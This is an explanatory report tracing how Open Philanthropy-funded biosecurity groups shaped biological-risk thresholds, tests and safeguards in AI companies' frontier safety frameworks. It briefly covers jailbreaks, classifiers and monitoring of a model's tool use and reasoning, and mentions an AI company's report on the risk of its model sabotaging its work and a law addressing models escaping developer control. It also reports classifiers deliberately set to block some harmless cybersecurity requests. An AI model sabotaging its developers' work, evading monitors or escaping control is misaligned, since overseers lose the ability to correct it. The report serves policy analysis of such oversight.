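# Open Philanthropy-funded biosecurity groups and the place of biological risk in AI companies' safety policies

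## The funder, the biosecurity groups and the companies' risk policies

Since 2023, the leading AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test their most advanced models for and what they will do when a model has one. The companies treat help with biological weapons as one of the most serious dangers, often as part of a wider category of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Open Philanthropy, called Coefficient Giving since November 2025, is a grant-maker with roots in the effective altruism movement. It has funded several of the organisations that supplied research, tests or advice on the biological danger.

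In January 2024, researchers at RAND, which Open Philanthropy has funded, reported that teams planning a mock biological attack did not do significantly better with a language model than with the internet alone. The AI companies still kept biological risk in their safety policies.

The funding alone doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy's concern about engineered pandemics was sound, or why AI companies used the work it funded. A donor convinced that such pandemics are among the worst things that could happen would fund research on them either way, and a company might use that research on its merits or simply because hardly anyone else had done any. Early documents do show that Open Philanthropy already held this view in 2015, when it made biology its top priority among global catastrophes, more than seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

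### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

In 2011 Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were launching a foundation called Good Ventures. They asked GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, for advice on what to fund, and together they set up GiveWell Labs. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and dropped "Project" from its name in late 2019. By mid-2025 it had directed more than $4 billion.

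Open Philanthropy announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025 and tied it to a plan to work with many more donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) acknowledges that for most of its history the organisation acted mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures. Its priorities in those years therefore determined where one couple's fortune went.

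Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good, and then act on the answer. It has most clearly influenced how Coefficient Giving chooses causes. The organisation judges a cause by its importance (how many individuals it affects, and how deeply), its neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and its tractability (how much progress more money would bring). Alexander Berger, now the chief executive, wrote in a 2014 post, *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, that the organisation had strong ties to effective altruists, and that most of the people he knew of who compared global catastrophes with one another had connections to the movement. So the organisation was taking much of its advice about which catastrophes deserved attention from people who already shared its outlook.

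### Why engineered pandemics

*Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving's write-up of its first look at the field, rests mainly on four conversations with outsiders between July and October 2013. Two were with staff of foundations that had funded biosecurity work, the Skoll Global Threats Fund and the Sloan Foundation. The others were with Michael Osterholm, who directs an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, and Tom Inglesby, who ran what is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The write-up describes the inquiry as "rather cursory" and notes that its writers knew of no systematic estimates of the size of the risks.

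The inquiry did find an odd pattern of spending. The US government put about $5.6 billion into civilian biosecurity in 2012, although less than a tenth of that went to programmes devoted solely to it. Foundations spent very little. Sloan paid out $44 million between 2000 and 2010 and then left the field, and Skoll spent roughly $1.5 million in 2011. Only philanthropists had neglected biosecurity, but Berger thought this still mattered because private money might influence a much larger amount of public money. The government spending also means that official worry about biological attack was well established before Open Philanthropy made any grants, so the funder can't take the credit or the blame for it.

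Berger's argument about scale was more distinctive, and it started from the difference between natural and human-made dangers. Homo sapiens is several hundred thousand years old. If nature had posed a 10 per cent risk of extinction every 10,000 years, the chance of surviving 30 such periods would have been 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent, so the natural risk is probably much lower than 10 per cent. Berger noted a flaw in this kind of reasoning, since only survivors can do it. Biotechnology is only decades old and has no comparable record. He thought that biological threats, geoengineering and perhaps AI each carried a chance of extreme harm that was very hard to quantify but might be 1 per cent or more over the next 50 to 100 years. Of the three, he would have picked biosecurity first.

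Tractability was the weak point, because catastrophes are so rare that a donor can hardly tell whether a grant has made one less likely. Biosecurity was somewhat more tractable than other risks, since some preparations for an engineered pandemic also help against natural ones, and people can check those benefits. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update*, from early 2015, gave this as one reason for ranking biosecurity as the top priority and looking for a full-time specialist. It also rated biological risk the most threatening on its list, except possibly AI.

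At that stage the staff still believed that natural pandemics, especially influenza, were the greatest current threat, and that engineered ones might overtake them later. Two years later they had reversed the order. Claire Zabel (2017), then on the Open Philanthropy Project's staff, told an audience of effective altruists that deliberate attacks were probably the biggest risk, followed by laboratory accidents and then natural outbreaks. Much of this change came from narrowing the question to events that could threaten the long-term future of civilisation, by which Zabel meant deaths in the hundreds of millions or even billions. Natural disease had not come near that toll in recent history. She granted that deliberate attacks hadn't either, but she worried that gene editing was improving, genetic material was getting cheaper to synthesise, and both were spreading faster than governments could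 respond. She called these views preliminary and said that many people in the field would disagree. She added that, until very recently, discussing attacks with more than a million deaths had been close to taboo in the field.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, tried to quantify the same concern. They count roughly one small incident a year, most with few or no casualties, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. But deaths from terrorism and war follow a power law, meaning that very large events are rare but not vanishingly so. For chemical and biological terrorism, each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an attack only about three times less likely. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended that curve to attacks killing more than 5 billion people, assuming that one attack of some size occurs each year and that a tenth of those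 killing more than 5 billion would end in extinction. They estimated an annual extinction risk of about 1.4 in a million. Multiplied by the 7 billion people then alive, this gives nearly 10,000 expected deaths a year, not counting the future generations on whom their argument relies most heavily.

Their other methods gave very different answers. One, based on estimates of laboratory risk, gave a figure as low as 1.6 in 100 million a year, using a conversion factor they call "somewhat arbitrary". An informal survey at an Oxford conference in 2008 had produced a median guess of 2 per cent by 2100, which is more than ten thousand times higher when spread evenly over the years. They say the true figure could be orders of magnitude away from any of these. The weakest step in the power-law estimate is extending a curve fitted to small attacks to attacks larger than any observed. Anyone who accepts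 that step has little reason to drop the concern because of one disappointing experiment, but without it the historical record gives little cause for alarm. For goals such as reducing the risk of catastrophic bioterrorism, the funder, Coefficient Giving, finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less useful and relies more on qualitative comparison.

AI played no part in the original case for biosecurity. But the 2013 inquiry included the expectation that people would need less training over time to misuse widely available biotechnology, which language models later seemed to fulfil. By 2026 the funder was citing AI as one of the reasons for biosecurity work. *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*, its call for new projects, warns that AI could lower the barriers for people seeking novel biological weapons.

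### The groups

RAND is a non-profit research institute best known for its work on defence. It also runs four research centres for the US government. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports that the institute has more than 380 clients, grant-makers and donors, and that most of its research has public or non-profit sponsors. Its AI work depends more on philanthropy. RAND describes much of the research at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology as self-initiated and donor-supported, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records a gift that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend at his discretion.

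SecureBio is a much smaller organisation that works on slowing, detecting and defending against catastrophic pandemics. Its AI team writes tests of models' biological knowledge and capabilities. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited these tests in model documentation or risk frameworks. The team has a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving and also licenses its tests to AI companies.

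The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a think tank in Whitehall that advises the British government on extreme risks, including AI-engineered pandemics. CLTR's *About* lists some of the ideas of effective altruism as one of several influences. Open Philanthropy placed its general support for CLTR under both its AI and biosecurity programmes.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security dates from 1998, and in 2017 it received what was then Open Philanthropy's largest biosecurity grant. In *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw little recent work on biological risks at the scale of a global catastrophe and little independent policy research in biosecurity of any kind. It recognised that the centre gave catastrophic risks a lower priority than Open Philanthropy did, and it said publicly that it meant to shift the centre's attention towards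 them. Under the plan, about a third of the centre's money and staff time would go to those risks, and the funder would offer continuing advice on which projects to put first. The centre's head, Inglesby, had been one of the four people the funder consulted in 2013, which probably reflects how few specialists there were to ask.

The other institution is the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit whose biosecurity programme received several Open Philanthropy grants. NTI announced one of these grants together with the arrival of Jaime Yassif as a senior fellow. Yassif had been Open Philanthropy's programme officer for biosecurity, and her good opinion of the Johns Hopkins centre had strongly influenced the decision to fund it.

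Because the field is so small, agreement among these groups is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be. The groups still have some independence. RAND published a result in 2024 that did not support the funder's concern, and the groups vary considerably in how much they depend on Open Philanthropy's money.

### How a frontier safety framework works

Most frameworks have the same basic parts, whatever the companies call them: threat models, safety tests, thresholds and protective measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the AI companies set up, covers all four for biology in its *AI-Bio Workstream*. An invented company, Acme AI, can illustrate how the parts fit together.

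Acme begins with a threat model, a description of who might do harm and how an AI model would help them. Its staff decide to focus on people who have a science degree but no laboratory experience, want to cause an outbreak, and would currently give up after repeated practical failures. They then set a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its protections. A model reaches the threshold if it would double the share of such people who can complete a harmless laboratory project of similar difficulty.

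Acme first tests a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of biology questions that it can score in an afternoon. If the model does better than trained biologists, Acme pays for a slower, more expensive trial with volunteers; if it does worse, testing stops. When a model reaches the threshold, Acme adds a classifier, a separate program that screens questions and answers for dangerous content. It also tightens security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that nobody can steal them and run a copy without the classifier.

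Outside specialists can affect every part of this. They have the most scope for influence at the start, because Acme must judge which attacker to imagine and cannot settle that by testing. A company that employs mainly software engineers will probably adopt someone else's judgement.

Acme also needs a rule for unclear results. It could apply safeguards only after a trial shows that the model helps, or apply them until a trial rules out help above the threshold. The two rules can lead to opposite decisions from the same data.

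### Uplift, novices and tacit knowledge

Acme's trial tries to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the internet alone. A model may give an accurate and alarming answer and still provide no uplift if an ordinary search finds the same answer just as quickly.

Much of the concern is about novices, people with little or no laboratory training in biology. Novices far outnumber experts, so a tool that made even a small fraction of them capable would greatly increase the number of possible attackers. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by a member of SecureBio's AI team, describes the danger as capability without the usual PhD-level training. Models might also help skilled people, and Mueller and Donoughe regard uplift for top experts as the hardest kind to measure.

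A novice's main obstacle may be a lack of tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions, rather than a lack of information. An experienced biologist, for example, can notice that an experiment is going wrong before any instrument shows it. If so, a chatbot that just produces more text should change little, but one that can work out from a description why an attempt failed may replace some of a supervisor's help.

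SecureBio calls its Virology Capabilities Test a tacit-knowledge benchmark and reports that leading models now score above human experts on its tests. But an exam can only test the tacit knowledge that someone has managed to put into a question and an answer. Mueller and Donoughe themselves treat what benchmark scores imply about real-world risk as an open question.

### Reading a trial

Acme's trial can illustrate the few statistical ideas that later evidence depends on. Suppose Acme recruits 40 novices and randomly assigns them to two groups of 20. The control group, which provides the baseline, has only the internet, while the other group also has the model. In the control group 4 people finish the project (20 per cent), and in the model group 8 do (40 per cent). The measured uplift is 20 percentage points.

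Chance could produce a gap like that, since one group may have had more able people. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the model made no difference. Here a standard test gives about 0.17, which doesn't mean there is a 17 per cent chance that the model made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so Acme has a null result, even though twice as many people succeeded with the model.

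A confidence interval is often more informative because it gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. A 95 per cent interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95 of every 100 repeated trials. Acme's interval runs from about −8 to +48 percentage points, so the model might slightly reduce the success rate or more than triple it.

The trial's estimate is this imprecise because the trial is small. If the model truly raised success from 20 to 40 per cent, a trial with 20 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about 28 per cent of the time. This chance of detecting a real effect is called statistical power, and Acme would need about 80 people in each group to reach the customary 80 per cent. With 100 in each group and the same success rates, the p-value would be about 0.002 and the confidence interval would run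 from roughly 8 to 32 percentage points.

A null result is reassuring only when the whole interval lies below the effect that would matter. Acme's threshold was a doubling, or 20 points, and its interval extends far beyond that. The trial gives Acme no reason to add safeguards under a rule that requires proof of uplift, or to remove them under a rule that requires uplift to be ruled out. Large trials can lead to the opposite mistake, which is to treat a small effect as dangerous because it is statistically significant. With several thousand volunteers, an uplift of 3 points could be highly significant and still fall well short of what counts as dangerous in Acme's threat model.

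## Where biology stands in the companies' policies

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have all named biological weapons in their frontier safety frameworks. Most of them also name cyberattacks, so a mention alone doesn't show that a company worries more about biology than about other dangers. Better evidence comes from how the thresholds are worded, which dangers triggered stronger safeguards first, and how much testing each danger gets. By these measures, biology came first at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but not at Google. By September 2026, cybersecurity had overtaken it at OpenAI.

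### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic loosely modelled the original policy's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that US authorities set for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. A model at ASL-2 might show early signs of a dangerous ability. Anthropic's example was a model whose bioweapon instructions were too unreliable to use, or no better than what a search engine would find. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, biological or otherwise, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed a low level of autonomy.

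Anthropic gave CBRN weapons their own threshold in version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024. A model would reach it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The only other full threshold was for AI that could speed up AI research. An earlier threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own became a checkpoint, which would prompt more testing but not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate, without setting a threshold. In March 2025 it added a higher CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

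Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The first two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and the other for novel ones. The remaining two cover misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. The thresholds no longer include radiological and nuclear weapons, and there is still no threshold for cyberattacks. The wording about people with basic technical backgrounds has barely changed since 2024, except that the weapons must now have "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

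Anthropic has made more changes to what happens when a model reaches a threshold. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Since February 2026, it has separated the measures it will take regardless of what competitors do from stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry but says it can't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The change did little to weaken the policy at the threshold for known biological weapons. Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its existing safeguards there, and it expects to meet its industry recommendation continuously, though it offers no guarantee.

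OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* as a beta version in December 2023. The framework had four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI rated models from Low to Critical in each. A model was rated High for CBRN if it could enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or enable anyone with the equivalent of an introductory undergraduate biology course to create a CBRN threat.

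In its revised framework of April 2025, OpenAI made biological and chemical weapons a category of their own, moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, and stopped tracking persuasion. A model now reaches the High threshold if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The fixed date matters because, if OpenAI compared each model only with the one before it, a long series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model crossing the threshold.

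OpenAI kept a version of the expert test for its Critical level. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, a model could reach that level by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or by completing the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. So a model that helped experts create something new but less than "highly dangerous" would have been High in 2023 but would not be High now on that ground alone.

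The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) covered biosecurity, autonomy, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. It set one biological threshold for models that significantly enabled non-experts to develop known threats, and another for models that significantly enabled people with PhDs to develop novel ones. In February 2025 Google replaced both with a single CBRN threshold. A model would reach it by helping a poorly resourced actor enough to substantially increase their ability to cause a mass-casualty event. The September 2025 version extended the threshold to moderately resourced actors and defined the effect as additional expected harm at a severe scale.

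Google widened its category from biology to CBRN, while OpenAI and Anthropic narrowed theirs from CBRN to biology and chemistry. The threshold for novices stayed much the same at all three companies and describes an attacker similar to the one in the Acme example. The companies have had more trouble setting a threshold for experts. Google dropped its separate one, OpenAI raised the level of danger required, and Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. This may be partly because help for experts is hard to measure. Experts can already do much of the work, so a company has to decide how much faster or better AI must make them before its help counts as dangerous.

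The other four companies published their frameworks later, in 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all seven companies had promised to produce a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* appeared that February, as did a draft of xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, which xAI replaced with a full version in August. The table describes these 2025 texts.

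| Company | Weapons named | What counts as too dangerous | Other main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Chemical and biological | The model gives significant uplift towards a defined catastrophic scenario (High) or uniquely enables it (Critical) | Cyberattacks |
| xAI | Chemical and biological, with others mentioned | The model answers 1 in 20 or more of a set of restricted questions | Loss of control |
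| Microsoft | CBRN | The model gives significant uplift to someone trying to develop and use such a weapon | Cyberattacks, advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | CBRN | The model's instruction would let a non-expert reliably produce and use such a weapon | Cyberattacks, automated AI research |

xAI's test differs in kind from the rest. The other companies ask what a model could do for an attacker, while xAI measures how often the model gives answers it is supposed to refuse. A highly capable model could pass xAI's test if it refused reliably, and a weak one could fail it by answering questions badly.

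### The decisions of May and July 2025

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had changed its rule about evidence seven months earlier. According to its changelog, version 2.0 of the policy required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic had thus chosen to apply safeguards until the evidence ruled out dangerous help from the model.

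In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had definitively passed the CBRN threshold. The company had been able to rule this out for every earlier model, but Opus 4's knowledge and abilities had improved, including in a trial Anthropic ran with novices, to the point where it could no longer clearly exclude the danger. Anthropic called its activation of the ASL-3 protections precautionary and provisional. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed under the ASL-2 safeguards.

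In October 2024, Anthropic described four planned layers of protection, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page: controls on who gets access, classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. CBRN weapons were the main concern behind the design. The resulting safeguards were the first stronger ones at a major AI company, and at launch their classifiers covered only biological weapons, because Anthropic believed that these accounted for the vast majority of the CBRN risk.

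The same concern shaped a smaller change on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, when Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that the CBRN danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. In its view, the few employees who might be able to steal a model would not change the risk much. This argument depends heavily on the novice threat model. If the main worry were a state weapons programme, a single stolen copy could matter a great deal.

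OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High in the biological and chemical category and switched on the safeguards that this level requires. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking a precautionary approach. It had rated an earlier reasoning model, o1, as Medium for CBRN. In February 2025 it had written that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June it had announced that it expected coming models to reach High.

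In September 2026 OpenAI was still applying the High rating "precautionarily", this time to GPT-6 Astra, after the model passed the company's indicative thresholds on three of four relevant tests. It said further laboratory studies with volunteers might eventually change that rating.

These decisions are much stronger evidence of how cautious the two companies wanted to be than of danger from the models, since neither company said it had shown that its models were dangerous. They also help explain why biology stayed in the frameworks after RAND's null result of January 2024. Under a rule like Anthropic's, a company can't lift the safeguards on the basis of an imprecise null result or a study of a less capable model than the one it is about to release.

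Anthropic also applied the rule to its threshold for automated AI research, so the rule didn't single out biology. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but found this increasingly hard to establish with confidence. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Biology came first at Anthropic because the company's biological tests were the first to stop giving reassuring results. That may be partly because Anthropic had a written threshold and tests for biology, but no threshold for cybersecurity.

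Google's record supports this reading. Its framework had thresholds for both cybersecurity and CBRN risks from the start. It also includes early warnings, which go off when a model comes close enough to a threshold that a later version might reach it. These warnings are less serious than OpenAI's High rating or Anthropic's ASL-3 decision. The cybersecurity warning went off first, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025, and the CBRN warning followed in August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

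Anthropic also gave broader reasons for caution about biology when it explained the safeguards on its Fable 5 model. It said that dangerous research can look like ordinary medicine. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom, for example, and someone with bad intentions could describe a harmful project in the same terms. Anthropic also cited the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, according to which several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. This second reason concerns states, whereas the thresholds that triggered the safeguards in 2025 concerned novices.

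### How much testing biology receives

OpenAI reported ten automated biological tests for GPT-6 Astra. Four relate to the High threshold and mostly cover laboratory troubleshooting. Four relate to the Critical threshold and cover abilities such as predicting how a change to a protein will affect its function. OpenAI is retiring the other two after this report. SecureBio ran the outside biology assessment and supplied the questions for one of the High tests. For cybersecurity, OpenAI used four public benchmarks and two internal tests, and its staff and an outside company, Irregular, also tested the model against real software.

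Chemistry receives much less attention than biology. OpenAI says that biological threats are potentially more severe, so it prioritizes biological tests. It uses their results as an indicator for the whole "biological and chemical" category, so the category's capability rating is in effect a rating for biology.

Biology accounts for half of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy, but it no longer seems to be the main subject of the company's safety testing. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, runs to about 210 pages. About 16 cover chemical and biological evaluations, 14 cover cybersecurity, 49 assess alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), and 27 assess the model's own welfare. Page counts are only a rough guide to effort, because a trial with human volunteers may take months and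 fill one page.

### Biology and cybersecurity

Biology is the leading danger in these policies by some measures but not others. It came first at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it still leads in the text of Anthropic's policy, but it no longer has the highest rating at OpenAI.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and rated it Critical in cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level in any category. OpenAI had already announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, applying the same precautionary reasoning it had used for biology. By the time of release, it had concluded that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

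Because of Astra's cyber abilities and its capacity to act autonomously, OpenAI had to apply safeguards even to internal use of the model. It isolated Astra more strictly, encrypted stored copies and monitored all its tool use, along with its written reasoning. In biology, Astra stayed at High. It fell short of OpenAI's provisional thresholds on all four current tests for Critical, although OpenAI acknowledged that those thresholds were difficult to set and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

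The two ratings are also based on different evidence. OpenAI can give a model real software and see whether it breaks in. During one test, Astra found and used two previously unknown security flaws. No company can ethically run the equivalent test in biology, so OpenAI relies on substitutes, such as exam questions about failed experiments and predictions about harmless proteins. A firm positive finding is therefore much harder to reach in biology, which helps explain why the biological rating has remained precautionary for more than a year while the cyber rating went from "cannot rule out" to a definite conclusion before the model's release. A lower rating in biology doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI considers a biological catastrophe less serious.

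Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and none for cyberattacks. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August assessment of its own models, finds it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the core threat models. He understands the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but he thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice.

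In practice, Anthropic restricts its models' cyber abilities even though its policy has no cyber threshold requiring it to. In 2026 it delayed the wider release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, and first gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. It also uses classifiers to block some cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.1, and deliberately set them to catch some harmless requests because the model's cyber abilities had grown. Anyone who judged Anthropic's priorities only by the table in its policy would overestimate how much it prioritises biology over cybersecurity.

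A model can cross a threshold without its developer rating the risk as high. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's documents, notes that the company considered Mythos Preview likely to have crossed the threshold for known weapons and still put the catastrophic risk at "very low but not negligible". According to Mowshowitz, by August 2026 Anthropic rated the biological risk as low but not negligible, and the risk from misaligned models as also low.

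### Anthropic's changed threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant threat actors. Since version 3.3 of the policy, in May 2026, it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The policy assumes a well-resourced team, for instance one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international programmes. The model must allow this team to do the whole job, from designing the agent to releasing it, when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The resulting weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

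The new wording is clearer and also harder to meet. Suppose a model halved the time such a team needed, but the team still had to recruit a leading specialist to finish the work. The model would plausibly have provided significant help, but it would not have replaced the specialist.

This difference appears to have affected the verdict on Anthropic's current models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), from the technology news site The Next Web, is mostly about that lapse but also compares the two thresholds. It reports that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report acknowledges that the company's models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors, but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, "may give significant uplift" would have been hard to distinguish from meeting the threshold, particularly because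 Anthropic used to require an affirmative case that its models were well short of it.

Anthropic says the revision will "better track the threat model of concern". Mowshowitz agrees that replacing rare specialists is a reasonable scenario to put first, but he worries about considering only that route to a novel weapon. More generally, he expects a company to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as though it had crossed one even if it hasn't. He thinks companies should need much stronger reasons to change their rules, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold.

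The change would matter most if it had led Anthropic to weaken its safeguards, and the evidence on that is mixed. The AI news site gentic.news reports that Anthropic introduced protections against both known and novel weapons with its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even though it had concluded that Mythos 5 met only the threshold for known ones. In September 2026 Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. But The Next Web notes that Anthropic had loosened the biology safeguards on one public model earlier in the year.

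The verdict could make the most difference to security against theft. For a model that crosses the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers protect the weights roughly to level 4 on RAND's scale, a level meant to stop even well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's own security is still at ASL-3, as Mowshowitz points out, and does not aim to stop attacks by states. If Anthropic concluded that its models had crossed the threshold, it would have to explain in its next Risk Report whether it met its own recommendation. It would not have to stop selling the models, because the recommendation stopped being a commitment in February 2026.

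### Laws and codes

Governments named biological weapons as an AI risk before any company had published a frontier safety framework. In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed voluntary commitments with the White House. They promised to test their models for several dangers, among them cyberattacks and the possibility that AI would lower the barriers to developing biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Anthropic published the first version of its policy two months later.

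Companies' safety frameworks have since influenced legislation in turn. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU Act. Companies that follow it must assess their most advanced models for four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The CBRN category includes both lowering the barriers for malicious people and increasing the harm they could do, so it covers experts as well as novices.

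California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model could do so by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control. Neither the European code nor the Californian law ranks biology above the other dangers it lists.

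The Californian law and the European code both cover a wider range of harm than Anthropic's policy does. An attack that seriously injured 60 people would count as catastrophic under the Californian law but would fall far short of the COVID-scale harm in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic acknowledges the difference and uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense rather than a legal one. It deals with the law and the code in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can change the biological thresholds in its own policy without changing what the law requires of it.

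## How the groups' work and money reached the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had both written biological thresholds into their policies by the end of 2023. If Open Philanthropy's grantees were the reason, their work or their people must have reached the companies before then and changed what the companies would otherwise have done. Many of the documented links date from 2024 or later. Grant records, contracts and board appointments can show contact, but they rarely show that it changed a decision.

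According to the records, Open Philanthropy grantees supplied some of the main tests companies now use to measure biological danger, and RAND helped the White House write rules on AI. The companies had already begun to treat biology as a leading danger after testing their own models with outside experts. But by then several people close to Open Philanthropy were also close to Anthropic, so the company's judgement was not fully separate from the funder's.

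### The grants

Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio $1,420,937 over three years to study ways to reduce risks from advanced biotechnology. Lists of its awards date that grant to November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. In November 2024 SecureBio received another $4 million over three years as general support. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* also lists $3.43 million for a programme that looks for dangerous pathogens by sequencing genetic material, and $570,000 for an early-warning project.

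The grants specifically for AI were much smaller. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records $37,000 in March 2025 to measure how a group of experts working together would score on the Virology Capabilities Test, so that SecureBio could compare models with a team as well as with individual virologists. Another $18,550 paid for an online dashboard of models' scores on biology tests. Together they were less than 1 per cent of the roughly $9.5 million in the six grants. SecureBio could also spend its general support on AI, and its AI team has since received its own multi-year grant, so the earmarked sums understate Open Philanthropy's part in that work.

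RAND received far more. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records $5.5 million in April 2023 for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records $10.5 million that October, for uses including RAND's graduate school and a new research centre on China. Open Philanthropy added $6 million in August 2024 for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

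A separate gift supported RAND's biosecurity research and its training of new specialists. Open Philanthropy gave the figure as $14 million in May 2024, but some secondary lists put it at about $17 million and date it to 2023. A later addition may explain the difference, since the funder sometimes adds to a grant after announcing it, as it apparently did when SecureBio's early-warning project went from $340,000 to $570,000. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who co-wrote the 2017 estimates of extinction risk from biology, recommended the gift. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend it, as with the other three.

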